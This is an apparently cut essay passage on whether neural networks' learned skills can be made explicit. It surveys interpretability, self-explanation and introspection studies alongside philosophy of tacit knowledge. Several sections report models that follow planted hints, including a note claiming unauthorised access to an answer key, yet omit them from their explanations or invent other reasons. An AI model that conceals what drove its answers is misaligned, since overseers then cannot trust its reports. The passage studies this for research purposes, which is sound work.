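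Even a perfect lens would show only the values a model is working with, not how the model computed them, as Nanda also pointed out. It can show that Opus 4.5 reaches 21 on the way to 49, but learning how the model adds 4 and 17 would still require tracing the circuit.

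## Whether models can explain their own behaviour

A language model asked why it gave an answer will usually produce a fluent reason. To check that reason, researchers need to know independently what influenced the model, and the easiest way is to introduce the influence themselves.

### Planting a hint

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always the first option. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models then favoured the first option on new questions and made up other reasons for choosing it.

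In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Its researchers planted six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026), which adapts them, describes a line claiming that a Stanford professor favours one option, an answer key hidden in the question's formatting tags, and a note that the answer came from unauthorised access to the key. The models in Anthropic's test used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning.

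*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) has the largest recent count, covering 10,506 answers that a misleading hint had swayed. The models mentioned the hint in both their reasoning and their final answer in 32.4 per cent of cases, only in their reasoning in 55.4 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. A user who read only the final answer would have seen no sign of the hint about two thirds of the time. The study searched for keywords, so it counted any mention of the hint, even if the model did not admit to being influenced. *Lie to Me* words its hints more bluntly than Anthropic did, which may have made its models both follow and mention them more often, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

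These tests show that a model can leave out something that decided its answer. They are much weaker evidence of how faithful explanations are in general, because each test looks for one influence the researchers already know about. Karvonen and colleagues, who also ran the prompt-editing experiments on natural behaviour, cite a training method that gained 35 percentage points on hint tests but only 2 on a broader set of questions. Stronger models are also misled by planted hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to study. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so even their written reasoning may omit what decided the answer.

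### Predicting the next answer

A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In a typical trial, a model reads a description of a patient, judges whether the patient has heart disease and explains its judgement. Another model, the predictor, then reads about a patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age, and guesses what the first model will say. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

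gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

If a predictor is right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 80 per cent with it, the gain is 0.1/0.3, or 33 per cent.

On 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics, every model's explanations made its answers easier to predict on average, with gains between 11 and 37 per cent. Models do not always give the same answer to the same question, so the largest possible gain for one Gemma model was 91 per cent. Its explanations produced a gain of 35 per cent. The gain also varied by subject, from 43 per cent on diabetes to 6 per cent on moral dilemmas.

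Some explanations were misleading. In roughly 6 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrongly after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Anyone who had relied on the stated principle would have predicted the second choice wrongly.

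When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were most common where the two cases differed in education or occupation, while differences in race, sex or age had no noticeable effect. So the models were not usually hiding influences such as these that they had been trained to avoid admitting. Mayne and colleagues concluded that most failures came from difficulty in stating how the model weighed the relevant facts, a difficulty the soybean pathologists also had.

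The researchers then replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations gave average gains of 30 to 36 per cent, depending on the family of models, and the substitutes gave 28 to 33 per cent. The difference was consistent but small, at 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. So about nine tenths of the benefit came from information that another capable model could have supplied. Nisbett and Wilson found much the same in their experiments with people.

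### Reports of strain

Some self-reports describe a condition, such as confidence or frustration, instead of a reason. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether such reports stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt and gave a new reason each time, and to rate their strain from 1 to 7 with each action. They could use a tool described as resetting their "internal processing state" to baseline, but it only returned a message that the reset was complete.

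After using the tool, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, although none of them completed the task. A neutral tool that reported the system's status had a much smaller effect, so it is unlikely that the ratings fell only because models used the tool when strain was highest. Szeider then told the models to base their ratings on task progress alone and to treat the tool's language as cosmetic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still lowered their ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to give a clear result.

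Szeider allows that the reports could be accurate. A patient who takes a sugar pill may truly feel less pain, and the tool's description may likewise have changed something inside the model. The experiment does not show whether it did. Either way, nobody should read the ratings as a measure of how the task is going. The result has less bearing on explanations of particular answers, which were not part of the experiment.

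### Are the explanations copied from people?

Sceptics think a model explains itself by writing what a person would probably say. It has read many human explanations, and its developers have trained it to give answers that people find helpful. A good example is Claude's claim to have carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to information about that process. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. Evaluators often judge explanations by how closely they resemble human ones, so a model can score well just by imitating them. This is a practical danger because people often find a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer is wrong.

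Critics also object to tests that delete words from a prompt to see whether the model's answer changes. Removing a comma can change the answer too, so a changed answer does not prove that the deleted words mattered. Karvonen and colleagues partly address this objection by collecting 30 responses to each version of a prompt and counting only large changes in how often a behaviour occurs.

The design of these models gives them some access to their own processing. When a model writes an explanation, its attention can draw on activations it computed for earlier words, including the words of the question and the answer. The experiment that swapped "Spanish" for "French" also showed that changing an internal representation can change what a model reports. Researchers have to test whether a model uses this access when it explains an answer, and training may affect the result.

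### Training a model to explain itself

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about how their own answers would change if a certain part of the prompt were missing. Without this training, the small model Qwen3-8B got only 14 to 18 per cent of these questions right, even when given a few examples.

The procedure starts with the original model. The researchers give it an exam question with the line "Hint: A" and again without that line. Suppose it answers A with the hint and B without it. The correct explanation is then that the answer would change to B. They collect many such cases and train the model to produce the correct explanations, while also penalising it for changing its ordinary answers:

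loss = error on the explanations + λ × drift from the original answers,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, learning to explain can disturb the behaviour that the explanations describe.

Even with the penalty, the model's behaviour drifts somewhat during training. For example, it might end up answering B with or without the hint. Its training examples still give the old explanation, "the answer would change to B", but the correct explanation is now "the answer would not change". These cases show whether the model has memorised facts about its former behaviour or whether its explanations depend on what it does now.

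The researchers therefore gave the trained model the questions again, worked out which explanations were now correct, and compared both the old and new sets with the model's own explanations. Where the two sets differed, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour 79 per cent of the time on the exam questions. The figure was 82 per cent for judgements of who was in the wrong in Reddit stories, where the removable part was an instruction that framed the story as someone else's. It was 63 per cent for requests that a model might refuse, where the removable part described the user's role. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. When they left out the penalty, the model's explanations fitted its old behaviour better than its current one.

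To check whether the new behaviour was simply easier to describe, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on the new model's explanations. The copy explained the new model correctly 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the new model itself.

They also took pairs of exam questions with the same hint but different answers, copied activations from one run into the other at one layer and word at a time, and measured how far this moved the answer and how far it moved the explanation. In the model trained with the penalty, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.89, so largely the same layers and words mattered for both. In the model trained without it, the correlation was 0.53. Some correlation is expected in any model, because the request for an explanation contains the original question, so the comparison between the two figures is more informative than the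 0.89 alone.

The coupling extended to behaviour that the model learned separately. Guo and colleagues taught a model arbitrary answers to nonsense questions, without any explanations, while training it to explain its answers to real ones. It then correctly explained 90.5 per cent of its answers to those nonsense questions and 79.8 per cent of its answers to new ones. This is the most promising part of the result because it suggests that developers could train a model once to explain itself and still get accurate reports as other training changed it.

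It is less clear why the method works. When the researchers corrupted some of the explanations, coupling appeared only if at least about 70 per cent of them fitted the model's current behaviour. Yet coupling also appeared when they used only explanations from a Llama model, which agreed with Qwen's own in just 53 per cent of cases. Guo and colleagues describe their account of the conditions for coupling as incomplete. Each model also learned about only one kind of prompt change. The method cannot work where a model always behaves the same way, because there is only one explanation to learn.

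There is a more basic limit to what these explanations tell anyone. A model can predict its answer without the hint by working through the question again and ignoring the hint, without examining how it reached the first answer. The person asking must also already suspect the hint, and could usually just delete it and see what happens. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on a much wider range of behaviour and found the same divide. Their models became good at saying whether a proposed edit would change their behaviour, about as good as the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation. Training them to give open-ended reasons went less well. The reasons helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the models confidently named specific edits that would often not have had the predicted effect. (Researchers have also trained add-ons that make a model report habits it has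 acquired, which *Introspection Adapters* (2026) tests as tools for audits.)

### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

A model that predicts its own behaviour may have learned how it behaves from examples, as an outsider could, or it may also use information that only it has, which researchers call privileged access. In the standard test, researchers train the model and a different model on the same records of the first model's behaviour, then compare their predictions.

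In 2024, Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model did. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models could sometimes describe a policy they had learned from examples that never stated it. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Song's group later found that models were no better at guessing their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are, than at guessing another model's.

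Later studies are just as divided. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models learned to explain their own features, and the effects of changing their activations or inputs, better than other models did, including more capable ones. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on records of themselves and of each other, and each did as well on the other's records as the other did. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), an observer built on the model itself beat outside models trained on the same data. But its training used only visible outputs, so it may have learned to model the behaviour without introspection.

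Resemblance may explain much of this. In the 2025 study of models explaining their own computations, an outside model gave better explanations the more similar it was to its target. A model is the closest possible match to itself, so if it works through a hypothetical question, it will tend to make the same mistakes it would make in reality, and so predict them correctly. A person can likewise find out whether they would laugh at a joke by running through it in their head, without knowing why it is funny. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that Binder's result is consistent with this kind of simulation. An advantage gained this way would still be real and useful, but it would not show that the model can describe how it reached an answer.

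Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which models learned to sort sentences by labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the sentences did at least as well as the models, so the models could have worked out the labels from the sentences, without self-knowledge. When the researchers chose labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell to about what they would have got by always choosing the more common label.

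### Injected concepts

An experimenter can rule out this kind of inference by changing the model's activations in a way that its input does not reveal. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised such a test in 2025 and describes it in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He found the activation pattern for a concept, such as writing in capital letters, by comparing prompts with and without it. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

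According to *Latent Introspection* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected about 20 per cent of injected concepts when Lindsey injected them at the best depth, around two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's released models reported one. In successful trials, the model noticed the injection before it had affected any text that the model could read back, which is fairly strong evidence that the report depended on the internal change. But Lindsey warned that much of the rest of the model's description might be confabulated, such as the emotional reactions to the concept that it described in a few trials.

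Singh and colleagues noticed that a model could score just as well on this test by detecting only that something was odd, since every trial with an injection involved both oddness and altered activations. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original test, but they often reported an injection on the new trials too. When the models could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama was close to chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites Lederman and Mahowald's related finding that models often detect that something is wrong and then make up which concept was injected.

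Singh and colleagues want more than accurate detection. A short program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal total passed a threshold. Its report would be correct because the alteration caused it, but few people would call that self-awareness. Their demand is reasonable if the question is whether models monitor their own thinking. A reliable alarm would be enough for someone who wants to know whether a model has been tampered with, though detecting one injection in five is far from reliable.

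Small models may be unable to report that their computation has been altered. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight models with between 0.5 and 15 billion weights, and asked each whether its computation had changed after either a real alteration or a sham one. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.5007. Yet linear probes on the activations of two of the models distinguished real alterations from shams with 95.8 and 75 per cent accuracy. Another model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence was lower after a real alteration. So the information was present but mostly did not reach the answer. Fine-tuning can teach a model to report it. A model that Ferrara trained on the task classified 100 real alterations and 100 shams without a mistake, and *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*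 (2026) describes similar success with other simple internal signals.

### When the report and the choice share a cause

For the purpose of explanation, introspection is self-report that is accurate because it depends on the state or disposition it describes. A model's self-report could also be accurate by luck, or because the model gives the reasons people usually give. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tried to rule out both, and then to detect the dependence without relying on the report's content.

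Researchers trained models to make choices for fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, might choose between washing machines that differ in noise, price and three other properties. Five random weights between −100 and 100 set each character's preferences. The model saw only the choices, and because the weights were random, it could not guess them from common sense. After training, the researchers worked out from the model's choices what weights it was using. In separate conversations, they asked it how heavily it weighed each property.

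The largest model, Qwen3-32B, learned to follow the hidden preferences before it could accurately report the weights it was using. After 1,000 training steps, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but its stated weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with the ones it used. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained to report anything. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose about as well but never reported their weights accurately in the standard set-up.

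The difference seemed to be where in the network the preferences were stored. The later version of the large model stored them five or six layers earlier, and Atkinson and colleagues suspected that this let the parts of the network that put information into words reach them. They tested this by letting training change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 40-layer model that had failed to report its preferences. Its reports became markedly more accurate. This suggests that a model can have a skill in a form it cannot describe, and that changing how it stores the skill can make it describable.

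To look for the shared cause directly, they built 32 matched pairs of models. Both models in a pair had learned the same character's preferences and chose equally well, but only one reported its preferences accurately. The researchers estimated how much each newly trained part of a model contributed to its choices and to its reports, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others, where 1 means identical. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of their trained behaviour.

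This is better evidence of introspection than accurate reports alone, and the method doesn't require anyone to understand the reports. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so the test can separate groups of models but cannot confirm that a particular model introspects. The preferences were also unusually simple, consisting of five numbers that the model multiplied and added up. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model with accurate reports and a low similarity score might be a "correct confabulator", meaning that it describes its preferences correctly but those preferences did not produce the description.

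## Whether the gap in networks is the same as the gap in people

A pathologist who cannot fully explain how he diagnoses soybean diseases and a language model that misreports how it adds seem to have the same problem, but the causes may differ. People fail to state their skills for several reasons, some of which may not apply to a network. If the problem is the same, the things that helped people, such as better questions and a better vocabulary, should help with networks, and Polanyi's and Oakeshott's doubts should apply to them too.

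### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge in a 2010 book, which *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) summarises. People can make relational tacit knowledge explicit, but it goes unstated because, for example, nobody asked, nobody noticed that it mattered, or someone preferred to keep it private. Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body, like a cyclist's balance, and Collins thought people could make it explicit in the sense that a machine could reproduce it. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and he saw no prospect of making it explicit in the foreseeable future.

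Collins's favourite example of the relational kind is an early gas laser. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) explains that scientists who built it from the circuit diagram naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser did not work. Groups with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the top electrode. This kept one wire short, which turned out to be essential, but people could copy the arrangement without knowing why it worked. The explanation reached the written literature only later.

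Much of what researchers have found inside networks is like this. Anyone who thought to look could have found the waves in the modular addition network, and once Nanda and colleagues had described them, any reader who knew some trigonometry could follow the method.

The somatic kind fits less well, because the same weights give the same skill on any suitable computer. Collins's standard for making it explicit, that a machine can reproduce the skill, is also too weak here. The digit reader would meet that standard as soon as its training ended, although nobody can learn from its 79,510 numbers what makes an 8 an 8. The network's layout is a closer parallel to the body. Atkinson and colleagues made a model better at reporting its preferences by changing which layers stored them, though nobody can make a comparable change to a cyclist.

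### What a community knows

Collins and Thorne argue that language models lack collective tacit knowledge. For a 2014 study, Collins sent several gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor who attacked the standard design of their detectors. One said it was professionally done, with clear figures and equations. They still chose not to follow it up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal's authors mostly cited one another, and the paper resembled other attacks on relativity that physicists had long ago stopped reading. Collins and Thorne say scientists learn to make such judgements during an apprenticeship, mainly by talking to other experts in small groups. Language models learn from text and have no access to those conversations.

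Collins and Thorne concede that a model might reach the same verdict from statistical traces in the literature, but reply that such statistics would count against every radical idea at the start, and that physicists know this is a danger. One respondent mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein.

This argument is about knowledge that models have not acquired, rather than knowledge that they have but cannot state. Collins and Thorne also claimed that models seem to get cleverer because people write more down, and that the technology will not exceed human understanding. They allowed that machines might contribute to sciences with very settled procedures, but their general forecast has not held up. In July 2026 mathematicians learned of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial formulas can be run backwards. Someone had found it with the AI model Fable,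 and nobody had written it down before.

Their point about communities has held up better. Chuma and colleagues report the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that AI results often come from people who cannot answer questions about them, and that these results lead to fewer seminars and collaborations and attract fewer newcomers. The proof or counterexample is completely explicit, but the shared understanding that usually develops around one is missing.

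But a network can learn some of a community's unstated judgement from a record of its choices. For *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2.8 million texts in seven fields, from mathematics to humour, along with the votes, prizes and acceptances the texts had received. They built one predictor from checks that a program can run, and a second that also used written criteria, such as "misdirection" for jokes, which a language model scored. They also trained a network directly on the texts and outcomes.

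Their measure is the chance that a predictor ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing scores 0.5. For votes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, 144 criteria reached 0.665, and they estimated that finding more would raise this only to 0.668. The trained network reached 0.792. The share of the predictable preference that the criteria captured was therefore

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 57 per cent.

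The network's score fell towards 0.73 as the researchers removed cues unrelated to quality, which would raise the share that criteria captured to a little over 70 per cent. Criteria captured at least 85 per cent in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61 and 85 per cent in fiction, humour and peer review.

The gap tended to be larger where more people took part in the judgement, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. Spangher and colleagues connect this with Collins's collective tacit knowledge, although they say they have not shown that the gap consists of tacit knowledge. A language model applied the criteria, so a more perceptive judge might narrow the gap, but they tried better prompts and larger models as judges and found only small gains. The study is good evidence that a network can learn something about a community's taste that a long search for written criteria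 misses. The taste still belongs to the community, though, and if it changes, the network will reflect only the old taste until somebody retrains it.

### Following a rule or merely fitting it

The philosopher Martin Davies proposed a stricter test for tacit knowledge in 1990. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains it with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". A system conforms to a rule if its answers match the rule. It knows the rule explicitly if it stores the rule and looks it up, as an expert system does. Davies placed tacit knowledge between the two. It requires one internal mechanism, a "causal common factor", to produce all the answers that the rule covers.

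Two versions of the toy network could give identical answers even if one has memorised every sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately and the other sends them all through one mechanism. If researchers alter that mechanism, every answer about the Eiffel Tower changes, whereas altering one memorised entry changes only one answer.

During training, the modular addition network changed from memorising answers to using a shared mechanism. By Davies's test, it then had tacit knowledge of a rule it had previously only fitted, although its answers to the training pairs were the same.

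Davies himself denied that networks with distributed representations could pass. He thought inputs must share some property to trigger a common mechanism, and he drew on Smolensky's observation that a network's pattern for "coffee" varies with context. If "a cup of coffee" and "drinking coffee" produce different patterns, nothing guarantees that the same mechanism handles both.

Budding replies that the patterns need only be close together, which language models achieve by giving similar lists of numbers to words with similar meanings. As evidence that a common mechanism follows, she cites a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a model's weights so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change mostly carried over to paraphrases of the sentence used for the edit and mostly left other facts alone. She calls this evidence preliminary, partly because neither result was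 perfect. In 2023 Hase and colleagues also found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well as edits where Meng's method had located the fact.

Closeness on its own proves little, since a network could process two similar inputs in different ways. The interventions matter more, and the Texas swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku supports her argument, as does the reuse of that model's addition feature in other text. So language models probably do have tacit knowledge of some rules in Davies's sense, while memorising or improvising elsewhere.

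That does not settle whether anyone can state the rules, because Davies's criterion concerns what causes the answers and Polanyi's concerns what the knower can tell. Budding separates rules that take a lot of work to find from structures that nobody could describe in meaningful terms even in principle. She adds that whether a structure can be described depends partly on the vocabulary available, much as Nyíri said of the sailor boy and his knots. Researchers have found many hard-to-find rules in networks. Nobody has shown that a network contains structures that are indescribable in principle, and it is difficult to see what experiment could.

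### Automatic and reportable processing

People cannot report most of what their brains do when they recognise a face or keep their balance. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory that a small part of the brain's information enters a "global workspace", where speech, reasoning and other processes can all use it. Anthropic's researchers drew on this theory when they looked for the representations that Claude can put into words, and then invited the two neuroscientists to comment.

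Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, find a similar division in Claude. The reportable part of its activations has a limited capacity and is used by many other processes, while routine work happens outside it. Information can also move between the two. For example, the information that the next word should be an adjective normally stays outside the reportable part but enters it when a task requires it. They compare Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 with choice blindness, but note that the evidence for this parallel is still thin.

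They also list differences:

- In people, a stimulus that reaches awareness sets off a sudden burst of self-sustaining activity after about a quarter of a second, while a weaker one dies away. Claude's later layers do settle on one reading of ambiguous evidence, but nobody has yet gradually strengthened a stimulus to look for a threshold.
- Claude can hold about 25 concepts in its reportable part at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory. Many of the 25 overlap, however, and later analysis suggested about six separate ideas.
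- The theory predicts specialised brain cells with long connections. In Claude the same units carry reportable and unreportable information.
- Brain activity sustains itself in loops, whereas a language model makes one pass through its layers for each piece of a word. The words it has already written do feed into the next pass.
- Claude lacks a body and a lasting memory of its own past, and its sense of self differs from a person's.

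Whether a skill can be put into words depends little on the differences in anatomy and more on memory. A person explaining a choice made a minute ago has to rely on memory, while a model in the same conversation can still draw on the activations it computed at the time. In a new conversation, the model has only the text someone gives it.

Dehaene and Naccache have a stake in the theory, and what lies outside the workspace may differ between networks and people even if both divide the labour in the same way. But the parallel does mean that Claude's inability to report something it uses is not, by itself, evidence that its processing is alien, because people can't report most of their own processing either.

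### Knowledge "to the system"

The psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith thought the important difference was what people do with a skill after they have mastered it. She saw children return to skills they already had and rework them into a form they could think about, which she called representational redescription. McClelland (2021), in *Representational Redescription*, gives one of her examples. French-speaking children correctly say "un mouchoir", which can mean either "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief". Later some of them say "un de mouchoir" for "one handkerchief", which is wrong but marks the difference. Later still they return to the correct phrase. They sound as they did at first, but she believed they now had a different representation behind the words, one they could use deliberately.

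Karmiloff-Smith and the philosopher Andy Clark argued in 1993 that the simple networks of the time did not redescribe their own knowledge as people do. Such a network's learning ends with implicit knowledge, while in people that knowledge is "the starting point for generating redescriptions". Dennett's *Learning and Labeling* (1993) quotes their summary that what the network has "is not yet knowledge to the system". Clark and Karmiloff-Smith suggested keeping the trained network and pruning a copy of it to its essentials, so that other processes could work with the pruned copy.

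Two replies in the same journal issue help in judging the recent evidence. Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, doubted that children needed new representations. She imagined a girl who draws people by a fixed routine and then leaves off a leg when asked to draw a man who does not exist. The girl could do this by applying the concept of a leg she already had to her usual routine. Dennett suspected that the ability depends on language. In his example, a child who mutters "Hot!" near the stove, barely understanding the word, acquires a label, and later she can think about the label itself.

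In 2021 McClelland, a pioneer of neural networks, thought Clark and Karmiloff-Smith were still largely right. His former student Andrew Lampinen had built a network that could turn its strategy for winning a game into one for losing it. But Lampinen had arranged that transformation, whereas Karmiloff-Smith's children transformed their knowledge on their own.

Their claim certainly holds for the digit reader, which can output only scores for ten digits. It is less clear whether it holds for large language models. Qwen3-32B could report its preferences only some time after it had mastered the choices, which is the order Karmiloff-Smith described.

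However, the explanation that Atkinson and colleagues suspected is closer to Abrahamsen's. The preferences ended up where the model's existing language abilities could access them. The model had also learned a great deal of language first, as Dennett would expect. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the model was examining its own skill to understand it, and Claude's line counts became reportable only when somebody asked. The 2026 findings therefore answer much of the complaint that a network's knowledge is unavailable to the network, but they do not yet show a model redescribing its skills unprompted, which Karmiloff-Smith cared about most.

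### Copies and borrowed reasons

However similar the two gaps are, researchers can do things to a network that they can't do to a person. They can copy its file, including the details nobody has noticed, whereas a laser's circuit diagram leaves such details out.

Researchers can also give identical copies of a model the same question, change one word or one activation for one copy, and run both versions as often as they like. Psychologists can't return one of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers to the moment before the choice and rearrange the stockings. Being able to rerun a model removes a major obstacle to checking its explanations, but it doesn't give researchers the concepts they need to state what they find.

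The other large difference makes networks harder to understand. People learn how to explain themselves from other people, but they often learn a skill and its explanation in the same lesson. A child whose teacher explains carrying the 1 may then add that way. Claude seems to have learned to add and to explain addition separately. So "I carried the 1" is decent evidence of how an adult did a sum on paper, but poor evidence of how Claude did it.

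Claude and the shoppers both gave plausible but wrong reasons, but this is weak evidence that minds and networks are opaque in the same way. Language models learn from text by people who explain themselves like this, so they may have learned to do the same. If so, the resemblance reveals little about how either one works.

### What AlphaZero taught the grandmasters

A network's knowledge can also reach people without being put into words. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became far stronger than any person. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes an attempt to teach top players something AlphaZero had learned and they had not.

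The researchers first compared AlphaZero's games with human games and found patterns that the human games lacked. They then looked for concepts in AlphaZero's activations, representing each concept as a direction that involves only a few of the numbers. They kept a concept only if another AI program could learn it and if it seemed new to human chess. For each one, they picked positions that showed it clearly. Four of the world's best grandmasters studied these positions for a fixed time, and all four then did better than they had before.

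The study tested four players and compared their scores with their own earlier ones, so some of the gain could have come from practice with this sort of puzzle. The result is still encouraging, because the researchers chose concepts that even these players were unlikely to know.

Teaching by example does not make the knowledge explicit in the sense of a description that someone can read and use. A player who learns a concept from chess positions may be no better able to state it than Polanyi's medical students were to explain an X-ray. But unlike the radiology teacher, the researchers could locate the concept as a direction in the network's activations and use that direction to choose the examples. The concept was therefore definite enough for a computer to work with before any person understood it.

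Whether that is enough depends on the purpose. A player who wants to win needs only the skill, but someone deciding whether to trust a system also needs a claim that other people can check, and a better feel for its moves does not provide one. A grandmaster who has absorbed the concept might later find words for it, but that is the old problem of getting human experts to explain what they know.

### Would a successful extraction refute Oakeshott?

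If Oakeshott meant every skill when he claimed that practical knowledge exists only in use, the digit reader's file of weights is a counterexample. A defender could answer that the weights came from practice, since the network guessed labels many times and was corrected against labels that people had supplied. In every case of extraction so far, the network had the skill before anyone wrote down its rules, as Oakeshott would have predicted.

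His suggestion that the written version always loses something worth having is weaker. Nanda and colleagues' account of their addition network leaves out parts of what the network computes, but those parts were mostly error, since the network did slightly better without them. This was possible because modular addition has exact answers. There is no such standard for a story that readers will like, and 144 criteria did much worse than a trained network at identifying one.

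Readers also still need some practice of their own, such as enough trigonometry to follow the account of the addition network.

Oakeshott's warning about correcting a practice to fit an abridged account of it has some direct support. Spangher and colleagues report that the more weight a preference model gave to written criteria, the more of the unwritten preference it lost, while the reverse did not happen. A developer who trained a writing model only on such criteria would make a mistake similar to the one Oakeshott saw in politics.

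For most skills, a successful extraction would probably be another abridgement, though for a few closed tasks it could be complete. Oakeshott could not measure what an abridgement left out, because only other cooks could say what was missing from a cookery book. With a network, researchers can build a second system from the written statement alone, run both on the same cases, and see where their outputs differ.

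## Writing a model's learned values as principles

Oakeshott's worry about abridgements mainly concerned conduct, and developers of language models have a practical reason to care whether he was right. They train models partly on examples of better and worse answers, and would like to read, in a page or two, what values the models have learned. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone could write such a page about a person's values.

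### McDowell's case against a moral code

A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, counts this sensitivity as a form of knowledge. One natural view is that the kind person knows a general principle, sees that it covers the case at hand and deduces what to do.

That picture requires a principle that someone could write down, and McDowell thought it quite implausible that any adult moral outlook could be written down this way. However subtle the code, its writer would find cases where applying it mechanically seemed wrong, even though they had not changed their mind. For example, sparing people's feelings is usually kind, but sometimes another person's right matters more. A kind person therefore has to be sensitive to fairness too, and by the same reasoning to everything else that can matter morally.

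McDowell gives the example of someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Whether the party or the friend's trouble stands out to the person reflects their outlook. McDowell denies that anyone could write out such an outlook as a ranking of concerns made in advance for every predicament life might bring.

McDowell argues that a person can judge consistently without following a formula. He uses Wittgenstein's example of a man who is told to keep adding 2. The man gets everything right up to 1,000, continues with 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that he is going on as before. His earlier answers fitted both ways of continuing. We are confident that people will not do this, and according to McDowell, our confidence rests on a shared human sense of what is similar to what, not on having detected a rule at work in their minds. If even arithmetic depends on that sense, moral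 judgement is no less rational for depending on it more obviously.

This part of the argument has less force for networks, because researchers can look for the mechanism. Anyone who understands the modular addition network has good grounds for predicting its answer to a sum it has never been given. McDowell allowed that a physical mechanism could support a prediction about behaviour, but he thought such a prediction did not address whether the person would see the new step as going on in the same way.

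Jonathan Dancy reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. He is the best-known defender of moral particularism, the view that morality does not depend on principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) sets out his argument that a reason for an action in one context can be a reason against it in another. For example, the fact that a remark would be funny may be a reason to make it in one conversation, a reason not to in another, and irrelevant in a third.

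Dancy's observation seems right, but it does not rule out a short principle. The ten-input function that answers yes when the number of yeses is odd can be described in one short sentence, even though no input always counts in the same direction, because the effect of one more yes depends on all the other inputs. The observation does rule out a list of features with fixed weights, and many written codes are essentially lists of this kind.

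### Must there be a pattern?

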